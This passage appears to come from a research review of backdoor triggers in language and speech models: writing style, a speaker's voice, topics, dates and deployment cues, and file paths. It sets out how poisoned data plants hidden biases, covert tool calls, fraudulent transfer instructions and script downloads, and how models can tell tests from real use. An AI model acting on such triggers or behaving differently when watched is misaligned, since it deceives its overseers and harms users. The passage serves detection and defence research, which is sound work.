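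| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 28.5 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 2.0 |

When the trigger was a legal writing style, GPT-3.5 showed the target behaviour on about a quarter of ordinary tickets, perhaps because complaints to a company are often formal. GPT-4 was much more precise, so some of these false triggers are due to the older model's limits. But finding no false triggers in 200 tickets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean many false triggers in a busy service.

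The tickets were also an ordinary sample, not one chosen to resemble the trigger. An average over all users can hide what happens to the few who write in the trigger style every day. A solicitor might activate a legal-style backdoor with most requests, and a teenager with none. If the backdoor made the model's advice slightly worse, the solicitor would have nothing to compare it with, and other users who tried to reproduce the problem in their own words would fail.

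Users could unintentionally activate a backdoor triggered by ChatGPT's writing style, because many people now ask a chatbot to polish their messages.

### A voice as the trigger

A speaker's voice can also be a trigger, whatever words are spoken. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to behave differently when one chosen person speaks. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning but does not have to tamper with any recording afterwards, because the chosen person's voice activates the backdoor.

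The fine-tuning first taught the model to tell speakers apart, then linked one speaker to the target behaviour. In the main test, the model had to output a fixed phrase for the chosen speaker and transcribe everyone else normally. OpenAI's Whisper-medium output the phrase on 90.2% of new recordings of that speaker, and NVIDIA's Parakeet on 97.0%. On recordings of other people from the same collection, Whisper-medium output it 1.7% of the time and Parakeet never did.

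Each of these averages covers three training runs, and the standard deviation for Whisper-medium was 14 percentage points. With four other people as the trigger, Whisper-medium's average success rate was only 50% to 68%. The team needed two minutes of real speech from the main target, but it added 18 minutes of synthetic speech in the same voice. Without the synthetic speech, the success rate fell to 72.6%.

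Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes both audio and text, were less precise. On a separate speech benchmark, they output the phrase for 26% and 19% of clips, none of them from the chosen speaker. Whisper-medium had no false triggers on that benchmark, but its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Someone testing the model could notice the extra errors without knowing about the backdoor.

As with writing style, false triggers can come from just a few people. Tests of Whisper used speakers whose voices, gender or accent resembled the target's. In one test of the largest model, all 22 false triggers among speakers with the same accent came from two people. But for another target, the false triggers on Whisper-medium came from 10 of the 16 most similar voices, at a rate of 10.9%. A standard measure of voice similarity did not reliably predict which speakers would cause false triggers.

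More complicated behaviours gave mixed results. When Whisper-medium was trained to reverse the meaning of the target speaker's sentences by adding or removing a "not", it succeeded 35% of the time. The unpoisoned model made the same changes 3.4% of the time, so the backdoor added about 32 percentage points. In another test, the backdoor was meant to insert a money-transfer instruction into the transcript, which the team then passed to an AI agent in a simulated bank. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction for 93% of the target speaker's recordings, and 48% to 82% of those transcripts led to a transfer, depending on the agent. Counting failed insertions, the highest overall rate would be about 77%.

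The backdoor was fragile in some conditions. Telephone-quality sound cut its average success rate on Whisper-medium to 53%, and results varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning on clean speech almost removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, even when the speech did not include the target speaker. The smaller Qwen model kept more of it, with its success rate falling only from 46% to 32% after fine-tuning on one clean dataset. The study covers five target speakers from a single collection of recordings, so it cannot show how many voices would work as triggers.

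Someone who reads only the transcripts cannot see this kind of trigger, because the text does not record who was speaking. They could still find the target behaviour by comparing the transcripts with the recordings.

### What this means for pretraining

The results for written style come from classifiers, fine-tuned language models and hidden prompts, so they are weak evidence about style triggers learned in pretraining. Qi and colleagues also poisoned a far larger share of their training data than Souly and colleagues did in the gibberish experiment. The numbers of poisoned texts are closer, since Qi and colleagues used about 1,400 film reviews and Souly and colleagues used 250 documents.

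A bigger difference is that a lot of clean text contains the trigger without the target behaviour, as with common strings. The web has a great deal of legal prose, poetry and scripture, so a model is unlikely to learn to associate one of these styles with the behaviour. If the poisoned documents also share something else, such as traces of the software that wrote them, the model may learn that as the trigger instead.

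Larger models may partly make up for this, since BERT learned sentence structure better than the LSTM did. A pretraining run with a harmless style trigger, planted as the Gaperon team planted its Latin phrases, would directly test which effect is stronger.

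## Topics and meanings as triggers

A semantic trigger is a topic or meaning, whatever words express it. Semantic triggers are hard to demonstrate because a topic usually comes with its own vocabulary. If a model answers in French whenever it is asked about growing tomatoes, it may be responding to the subject or only to the word "tomato".

### A test for semantic triggers

A tester can check whether a backdoor responds to meaning or to specific words. One test paraphrases the prompt, and another keeps its words but changes its meaning. A backdoor triggered by meaning should still activate in the first test but not in the second.

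| Question | Contains "tomato" | About growing tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Why do my tomatoes split? | Yes | Yes |
| How do I get a tomato stain out of a shirt? | Yes | No |
| Why do my love apples split? (an old synonym) | No | Yes |
| Warum platzen meine Tomaten? (German) | No | Yes |
| Why do my San Marzanos have black ends? (a variety) | No | Yes |

A model with a string trigger would answer the first two questions in French, while one with a purely semantic trigger would answer all but the second in French. Many real models are probably somewhere in between. A model that switches to French for the synonym but not for the German question may have learned the topic only in English. One that doesn't switch for the last question may have a semantic trigger but not have learned that San Marzano is a tomato.

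The first half of the test is easy to get wrong, because a paraphrase can leave the trigger in place. In one example from *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the trigger was an emoji. A second model paraphrased the prompt but kept the emoji, and the backdoor still worked. If a backdoor still works after a paraphrase, that is evidence of a semantic trigger only if the paraphrase replaced the original wording.

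Topic triggers are hardest to distinguish from string triggers when the topic is a person. Nearly every question about Joe Biden contains "Biden", so a tester can't use ordinary questions to tell whether a model responds to the man or the name. The tester would need questions that identify him only by his office, and questions about other people called Biden. A company's name in a file path can also activate an ordinary-string trigger when nobody is discussing the company.

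Since models rarely pass or fail outright, the result should be a difference between two rates. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, define it as

$$
\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{topic present}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{topic absent})
$$

where both probabilities cover many phrasings of each prompt. If the model answers 90 of 100 tomato-growing questions in French and 5 of 100 others, the difference is 85 percentage points. The "others" should include questions like the one about the shirt, or a string trigger will get the same score.

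### Virtual Prompt Injection

Topic triggers for chatbots largely go back to *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). The poisoned model behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's request, but only when the request fits a chosen topic. The instruction appears neither in the prompt nor in the training data. The poisoned training examples pair ordinary questions on the topic with slanted answers, and the model learns to slant its own answers in the same way.

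Yan and colleagues poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early chatbot with 7 billion weights. They asked it 200 new questions on each topic and used ChatGPT to judge whether the answers were negative. For comparison, they took the older OpenAI model that had written the poisoned answers and explicitly told it to answer negatively.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca (% negative) | Poisoned Alpaca (% negative) | OpenAI model told to be negative (%) | Most similar other topic, clean to poisoned (%) |
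|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 | Kamala Harris, 0.0 to 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 | DeepMind, 6.2 to 11.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | Euthanasia, 7.3 to 10.2 |

The backdoor was about as strong as the open instruction, and it spread little to similar topics. But the comparison changed the name and the subject together, so it can't show which one the model had learned. In another experiment, the trigger was any request for Python code, and the target behaviour was to add a line that prints a fixed message. The poisoned model added the line in its answers to 39.6% of Python problems and 3.0% of Java problems. No single name defines that topic, although Python has a recognisable syntax.

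Very few poisoned examples were enough to slant the model's answers. With 26, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40% were. However, only seven of Alpaca's original examples mentioned him. When the team added about 520 clean examples about Biden to a dataset with 260 poisoned ones, the negative share fell from 44.5% to 13%. A topic trigger in pretraining data would face far more competition from clean text, as common strings and styles do. Yan and colleagues suspect that answers about OpenAI were easier to slant than answers about abortion because OpenAI was newer and the model had read less about it.

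An attack triggered by a topic is loosely called a "backdoor", but the strict term is "targeted poisoning". The trigger is the subject the user asks about, so nobody has to add anything to the prompt.

### Topic triggers compared with string triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds directly in more than 1,000 evaluations. The researchers assume that the attacker is the model's developer, who can poison any share of the fine-tuning data. Most experiments used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and the same three topics as the Alpaca study.

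Two of the attacks tested used string triggers, which were ordinary words added to questions on the topic. CBA needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. EmbedX changes the words' embeddings directly, which someone who only supplies data could not do. The other three attacks used topic triggers. They were Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and preference training, which rewards the slanted answer over the normal one.

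GPT-5-nano scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the team divided the scores by 10. A score of 0.4 therefore means that answers were mildly negative on average, not that 40% of them were negative. The clean model scored 0.13. The table shows results for the attempts to make the model negative, averaged over the three topics. The last three columns are also averaged over all four poison rates.

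| Attack | Trigger | 5–50% poisoned | 100% poisoned | All rates | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | String | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | String | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

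Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than string triggers at producing negative bias. The averages support this, but much of the lead comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, which had an advantage unrelated to its trigger. Its training answers came from GPT-4, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. The team suggests that this is why the attack succeeded. Plain fine-tuning, which used Llama 2's answers, did no better overall than the string triggers.

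Plain fine-tuning also barely worked until every training example was poisoned. The data then contained no normal answers on other topics, so the model may have become more negative about everything. The study measured general knowledge but not negativity on unrelated topics, so its results don't rule this out.

The attempts to make the model more positive seemed to fail, with no average score below 0.10. As evidence that positive answers were harder to learn, the team reports that the clean model assigned them lower probability than negative ones. But the result is also partly due to the scale, which measures only negativity, so a neutral answer and a very positive one can both score zero. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and their backdoor raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73%.

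Of the two defences, CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal signals change more smoothly from layer to layer. It removed most of the bias from the other topic attacks but none from Virtual Prompt Injection. It also lowered the models' scores on a standard knowledge test from a clean level of 0.46 to averages between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the attack. The other defence, CleanGen, runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives unusually high probability. It brought bias close to the clean level for every attack with almost no loss of knowledge, but it requires running two models. The trusted model was also the clean version of the model under attack, and someone who had that would usually just use it.

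### Semantic containment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) examines whether a trigger can confine this behaviour and whether the trigger works through its meaning.

Saxena fine-tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on harmful medical advice. Every training request told the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered eight open questions, such as what they would do as world leader, 50 times each. With the tag instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% without it. The models had learned to link misaligned answers to the instruction even though no training example showed good behaviour without it. The separation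 was weaker for models trained on financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without the instruction.

Saxena then reworded the tag instruction for one of the models, Qwen 2.5. The original wording led to 21.8% misaligned answers and the two rewordings to 11.2% and 10.0%, compared with under 0.2% without a trigger. In a separate experiment, the trigger was an instruction to start the answer with "it looks like a duck". This led to 17.5% misaligned answers, while "it quacks like a duck" led to 23.8%.

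True paraphrases of the original trigger roughly halved the rate. The phrase about quacking like a duck raised it from 17.5% to 23.8%, but that phrase differs in meaning from the original, which was about looking like a duck, so the rise does not show that a paraphrase worked better. It is also weak evidence that the new phrase works better than the original, since it rests on only eight questions.

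Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to exact wording. The tests give good evidence that exact wording isn't needed, since the reworded triggers still worked. But they don't establish that the models respond to meaning, because the rewordings kept some of the original words. Both rewordings still named the two tags, and every variant of the other phrase contained "duck". No test used an unrelated phrase in the same kind of instruction, such as "it looks like a bus".

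A simpler explanation for the tag result is that the trigger could be the start tag the model itself writes. A model that obeys any version of the instruction begins its answer with this tag, just as the harmful answers did in training.

### Whether exposure leads to discovery

People ask about politicians and companies all the time, so a backdoor triggered by such a topic would probably activate often, which makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack. But a mild bias can go unnoticed however often it appears.

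Users raise such topics, but each user does so rarely. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. At 0.04%, a service with a million conversations a day would have 400 about abortion daily, but a person who has ten conversations a week would raise it about once in five years. A backdoor triggered by a topic could therefore activate hundreds of times a day across a service while hardly any user saw it twice.

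The same experiment gives some evidence on whether users notice. A randomly chosen group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. On a five-point scale, this group rated the chatbot 0.12 points more biased than people with the normal version did, and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it.

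These differences are real but tiny. They appear when researchers compare large groups, and a developer could not use them to identify the affected topic. They may understate what an exposed user notices, because 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more alert. The chatbot mostly brought up basic income in passing, whereas a topic backdoor would slant the answer to a question the user had asked.

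A bias too mild to notice may also have little effect. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. People rated the open conversation as far more biased.

The Alpaca experiments suggest that testers are better placed than users to detect the bias. When Yan and colleagues read the slanted answers, they found the bias hard to identify without checking other sources. But GPT-4, asked only to rate quality from 1 to 10, gave the poisoned model an average of 5.3 on Biden questions and the clean model 7.3.

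Filtering training data by quality worked against some slants but not others. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and kept only the best, about 9,200 of 52,000. When the slant was against OpenAI, about three of the 520 poisoned examples remained. When it was in favour of Biden, about 106 remained, and the poison rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.14%. The clean Alpaca model was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time, so a little more praise was hard to spot. Poisoning raised that figure only to 93%.

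The exposure argument therefore works well for a blatant target behaviour but is much weaker for a slight bias. Even when the bias is slight, testers can guess a topic trigger, unlike a rare string. For example, anyone who checks a chatbot for political bias will ask about politicians.

### Planted triggers and unintended bias

Finding a bias on some topic does not show that anyone planted it. The clean version of Alpaca gave negative answers to 35.5% of questions about Donald Trump and to none about Joe Biden. The version with a planted bias against Biden gave negative answers to 44.5% of questions about him. A tester who saw only the finished models would have no good reason to call one bias a backdoor and the other an accident.

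Min and colleagues tested an automated check that asks a model the same question several times. It flags the question if nearly all the answers mean the same thing and most other models disagree. They fine-tuned four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure, mixed with 100 ordinary examples. The models then gave negative answers to 73% to 88% of questions about that person, and the check flagged at least 71% of a set of such questions for each model.

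The team also ran the check on five ordinary models and found suspicious answers on 9 of 12 topics. One version of Mistral answered that there is no valid philosophical argument for uncertainty about vaccines. These cases scored between 85 and 100 out of 100, while the deliberately biased models averaged between 86.5 and 91.7. An unmodified version of Llama was also flagged for negativity about the same public figure. Min and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and say that showing intent would take training data records or evidence from inside the model.

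The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is a real case where the cause is disputed. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code for 19% of ordinary requests and 27.2% of requests that said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and suggests that political training taught it negative associations with certain groups and places, which affected its code. The model also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Deliberate training seems a more natural explanation for those refusals, so one model may have both deliberately trained and unintended behaviour on closely related topics.

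Comparing different models, or copies of the same model, can narrow down the source of a bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of mostly Western models on topics sensitive in China, but not on American political topics. A copy hosted by Amazon did not show the difference. If both copies have the same weights, something around the model, such as hidden instructions or a filter, must cause the difference. But CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly and still got refusals, so at least those refusals come from training.

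If models from several unrelated developers share a bias, it probably comes from common web text. This is only a rough guide, since poisoned text on the open web could reach several developers, and a bias found in one model may come from that company's ordinary post-training. A narrow bias is not necessarily planted, either. The planted bias against Biden hardly affected answers about Harris, but clean Alpaca's unplanted bias separated Trump from Biden just as sharply.

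Comparing a model before and after a training stage shows whether that stage introduced the bias. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, using only the two models' outputs. It looks for tasks where the fine-tuned model consistently adds content that the original did not, and it worked well across 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms on clean ones. Harmless fine-tuning also changes behaviour, so a change alone does not prove poisoning.

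A developer with the training data can go further and retrain without the suspect documents. If the bias disappears, those documents caused it. Min and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their fine-tuning with the answers about the public figure shuffled, and the model behaved like a clean one. Repeating a large pretraining run would be extremely expensive, so a developer would have to use a smaller model and hope that the result holds for the larger one.

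Even then, the developer would know which documents caused the bias but not why people wrote them. The strongest evidence of intent would come from outside the model, such as a supplier's instructions to its writers or a set of accounts that posted the same claims in the same week. Such evidence may not exist for web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* finds that comments posted on other people's websites are a feasible way to get text into pretraining data. An opinion planted this way would appear among sincere ones on the same page, some of which may be identical to it.

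## Dates, signs of deployment and the machine's surroundings

A situational trigger is a fact about when or where a model is running. For example, a backdoor might make a model reply in French only on Sundays, or only after a company has deployed it. The user does not have to type anything unusual to activate it.

A language model has no clock and cannot look around, so it can respond to its situation only through its input. The user's message is often a small part of that input, especially for an AI agent, which is a model that can use tools and run commands. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* writes the condition for a backdoor in such a system as

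$$
T(x, e, m, h) = 1
$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $e$ is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), $m$ is stored memory and settings, and $h$ is the state of the software that runs the model. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A tester who tries thousands of questions varies $x$ but may leave $e$, $m$ and $h$ unchanged.

### Stated, inferred and environmental cues

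A cue is the part of the input that reveals the situation. A stated cue gives the fact directly, such as today's date in the system prompt or a tag that marks the request as coming from deployment (real use, not a test). An inferred cue only implies the fact, so the model has to work it out. An environmental cue is a name, path or file that the user's machine supplies. In each of these examples, the model replies in French.

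| Kind of cue | What the input contains | What the backdoor responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A system prompt that gives the day as Sunday | The stated day |
| Inferred | A user who says the church bells woke them and the post won't come until tomorrow | The conclusion that it is Sunday |
| Environmental | A file in a folder called "sunday-rota" | The name of the folder |

A tester can test for a stated cue by editing one field. Testing for an inferred cue requires a convincing situation, and testing for an environmental cue requires some idea of what is on other people's machines.

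Real triggers do not always fit into one kind. Many models come with a chat template, which is code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) note in *The Date You Didn't Set* that templates from several companies add a date to this text, almost always the current one. The date is a stated cue because it appears in the model's input, even though the user did not type it and may never see it.

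*SilentCall* used a date in the system message as its trigger. The backdoored agents made a hidden tool call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with earlier dates. The tests included no later year, so they do not show whether the agents had learned to respond only to the string "2026" or to any date from 2026 onwards. In the first case, the backdoor would stop working at the end of 2026.

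*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used the user's location and internet address as triggers. Both come from the user's surroundings, but the software writes them into labelled fields in the system prompt, where a tester can change them as easily as a date. It therefore makes sense to treat them as stated cues too.

*ContextBench* (2025) includes one model fine-tuned to respond to headlines from 2023 and another fine-tuned to respond when a system log indicates that someone is auditing the model. The headlines are closer to an inferred cue, because they seldom give the year and the model has to recognise the events as recent. But if most of them named the same new politician, the name alone might be enough, and the backdoor would have a string trigger. The log could be a stated cue, such as an entry reading "audit mode on", or an inferred one, such as a record of someone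 opening the model's files one after another.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives a clear example of an environmental trigger, a directory that includes a specific file. The agent finds the file only when it lists the directory, perhaps halfway through a task, so a tester who reads only the agent's first response would not see the backdoor activate.

A trigger can be both ordinary-string, which describes what it looks like, and environmental, which describes where it comes from. A company's name in a file path is one example. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the path was in the user's typed request, but it still reflects the user's environment because people type the path where their files are stored.

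With inferred date triggers, it also matters what date a model assumes when nothing in the text indicates one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this is usually a date near the end of the model's training data. One of the paper's two measures uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", the likely next word is "was", and with a year far in the future it is "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones. In 13 models without post-training, it was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data.

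The other measure is the model's answer when asked for the year. When the system prompt stated a different year, the model's answer matched that year 94.6% of the time, but the implied year matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model with no date in its input therefore does not detect the passage of time, so a backdoor meant to start next year needs something in the input to show that next year has come.

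### Why good test results say little about other situations

Situational triggers worry testers because of an argument with four steps:

1. A test covers some situations and leaves others out.
2. A backdoor's cue may be missing from every situation the test covers, for example because it is a date next year or a folder on a customer's machine.
3. Without the cue, a backdoored model behaves like a clean one.
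4. The two models would therefore get the same test results, so good results cannot tell the tester which one they have.

Tests cover fewer situations than they seem to. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used testing packages and leaderboards, and none of them fixes the date by default. If a template reads the date from the computer's clock, a test with thousands of questions may cover only a single date. They also checked 16 papers that had tested models with such templates. None reported the date, although 13 named the graphics processor.

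The second step also applies to rare strings, since ordinary tests don't contain them. But somebody has to put a rare string into the input, while a date reaches every user at about the same time without anyone entering it. A company could therefore run a model for a year without complaints and still know very little about how it will behave the following January.

Good evidence supports the third step. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model in *SilentCall* scored 55.6 and a clean model with the same fine-tuning scored 55.3. The poisoned model scored lower on one test of social bias, 84.6 against 92.3, but with only one clean model for comparison, the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

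The backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. A false trigger rate of 0.6% means about six hidden tool calls in 1,000 ordinary requests. A tester could find these by reading the calls, but probably not by looking at the scores. One of the six poisoned models made no hidden calls in 1,000 requests with earlier dates.

Models can also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere when nobody has planted a backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that fine-tuning had made misaligned. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test but still gave many when the system prompt was about coding. Several different coding prompts had this effect, so the cue was not one exact string.

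Safety training has the same weakness as testing, and earlier researchers built models whose year-triggered behaviour persisted through it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Write $H_{\text{test}}$ and $H_{\text{deploy}}$ for the average harm a model does in tests and in deployment, and $B$ for the greatest harm one action can do. Then

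$$
\left| H_{\text{test}} - H_{\text{deploy}} \right| \le B \sqrt{2\, I(Z; S)}
$$

$Z$ is everything the model sees, and $S$ is the setting, either test or deployment. Their mutual information, $I(Z;S)$, measures how much the input reveals about the setting. If $I$ is 0, the model must do equal harm in both settings. If $I$ is 0.02, the difference in harm can be at most 20% of $B$. If tests and deployment are equally common and the input always reveals the setting, $I$ is about 0.69 and the limit is 1.18 times $B$. That limit rules nothing out, because the harm can't exceed $B$ anyway.

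A date in the input has this effect if all the tests take place before release. Running more tests of the same kind does not lower $I$, but making tests look more like deployment does. The formula also works only if an action counts as equally harmful in tests and in deployment, which is an awkward assumption for an agent because deleting a file in a test harms nobody.

The argument is about what tests can rule out, and is not evidence that any particular model has a backdoor. Good test results still rule out a model that misbehaves all the time.

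### Stated cues are cheap to vary

A tester can search for date triggers by changing the date. Zahran and colleagues measured how far each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted the next-token probabilities of six models, so a complete search of a few years is feasible. This method takes much less work than generating and marking full answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, ran full tests of nine models on the dates of 2024, which took 365 runs for each model and dataset.

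The number of dates a tester needs to try depends on how often the trigger occurs. If a backdoor activates every Sunday, 20 random dates will all miss it about 5% of the time, or $(6/7)^{20}$. If it activates on one day of the year, they will all miss it about 95% of the time.

Clean models' answers also change with the date, which is a bigger difficulty. Zahran and colleagues fixed everything else, so repeating a run on the same date gave identical text. Between two random dates from the three years, the answers to a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the median change in accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points.

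Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found larger gaps by comparing each model's best and worst dates. The average gap was 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 points on a mathematics test, where one model's score varied by 14.4 points. No date was consistently good or bad across models or datasets, so the researchers describe the date as noise specific to each model and dataset.

As with style triggers, this variation in clean models matters mainly when the target behaviour is subtle. In the same study, scores on a programming test varied by 1.8 to 7.3 points between a model's best and worst dates. A backdoor that made code slightly worse on one date would be hard to distinguish from those differences. To detect it, a tester needs to compare the model with a clean one on the same dates, or look for a particular behaviour instead of a lower score.

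Safety test results can also vary with the date. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that had made a small Llama model comply with harmful requests on one date. On eight other dates, between 68% and 85% of them still worked.

Even clean models can react strongly to particular dates. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates in any year and found some that lowered the accuracy of Llama models by up to 36.5 percentage points. The models often refused to answer because the date seemed wrong, as with one in the year 3846. Part of the cause seems to be that their templates give the end date of the training data just above the current date. Like a bias on a particular topic, a strong reaction to a date does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

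Testers also can't always control the date. OpenAI's servers add it to the input of GPT-5.1, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had to run their tests on seven consecutive days in December 2025 to see its effect. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4%. An outside tester could add a different date to the prompt, but the input would then contain two conflicting dates.

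A backdoor may also require several cues at once. With 1,096 dates, 200 countries and 50 tools, a tester would face nearly 11 million combinations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that triggers that depend on the surrounding system are particularly hard to test exhaustively from the outside for this reason. The reply therefore works well for a single stated cue with a visible effect, such as the one in *SilentCall*, if the tester can set the date and thinks of trying it. A tester who has the model's weights can also search for the trigger directly, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tried their scanner on year and deployment-tag triggers.

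### Inferred cues require good judgement

Another reply is that an inferred cue works only if the model judges its situation correctly. If a backdoor is meant to activate only in deployment, a model that often mistakes tests for deployment will reveal the backdoor during testing.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The newest model in each company's family did best.

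Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell a test from real use when asked directly is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But this assumes the models answered honestly, which the study did not check. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, so they probably differ from the requests any one company receives.

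The models' judgements depended partly on writing style. Every model rated transcripts generated by Claude models as more like real use, and which model generated a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A backdoor that relied on such judgements might therefore respond partly to the style of earlier messages in a conversation.

However, a model does not need to distinguish tests from deployment very accurately to pass a test. It could activate the backdoor only when the input looks overwhelmingly like deployment. Suppose the model scores how much each input looks like deployment, the scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and the backdoor activates in only one test in 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would still activate in about 9% of real use. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would activate in about 2%, which would be 20,000 activations a day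 for a service with a million daily requests.

That calculation is only an illustration. The scores in *EvalDetectBench* come from at most five yes-or-no answers, too few to show whether a model could be that selective, and training might produce a much less selective backdoor. Still, the calculation suggests that imperfect judgement makes an inferred trigger fire less often in real use without necessarily making it visible in tests.

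Models also seem to contain the information that a backdoor triggered by signs of deployment would need. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal signals of all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This does not show that the difference affects what the models do. Poisoned training examples could presumably teach a model to act on it, as they do with other triggers. It is less clear whether poisoned pretraining text could do the same, because the model would have to learn both what the situation means and what to do in it.

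### A backdoor triggered by file paths

Neither reply applies to environmental cues. An outside tester cannot list the folder names on every customer's machine, and the model only has to recognise a name. Hu and colleagues tested such a cue, and their study is more realistic than most because they poisoned only the pretraining text.

The researchers trained models from scratch using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The models had 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and they trained each one on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents. They then turned every model into an agent for writing computer commands through clean post-training, which included example conversations, preference training for safety, and practice on tasks that a program could check.

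The target behaviour was a command that downloads a script from an outside address and runs it. The trigger was the name of an AI company in a file path for some models and a rare string for others. The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts and ran every prompt 32 times. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

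| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Success in at least one of 32 attempts (%) | Success in a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | 600 million | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Company name in a path | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Company name in a path | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
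| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rate for 32 attempts, arguing that an agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a user who makes one request. In the largest model, that rate was about half for the company name and less than one in fifty for the rare string.

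Some prompts activated the backdoor far more easily than others. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. A tester who knew the rare string but tried it in only a few requests could easily conclude that it did nothing.

#### Why the two triggers are hard to compare

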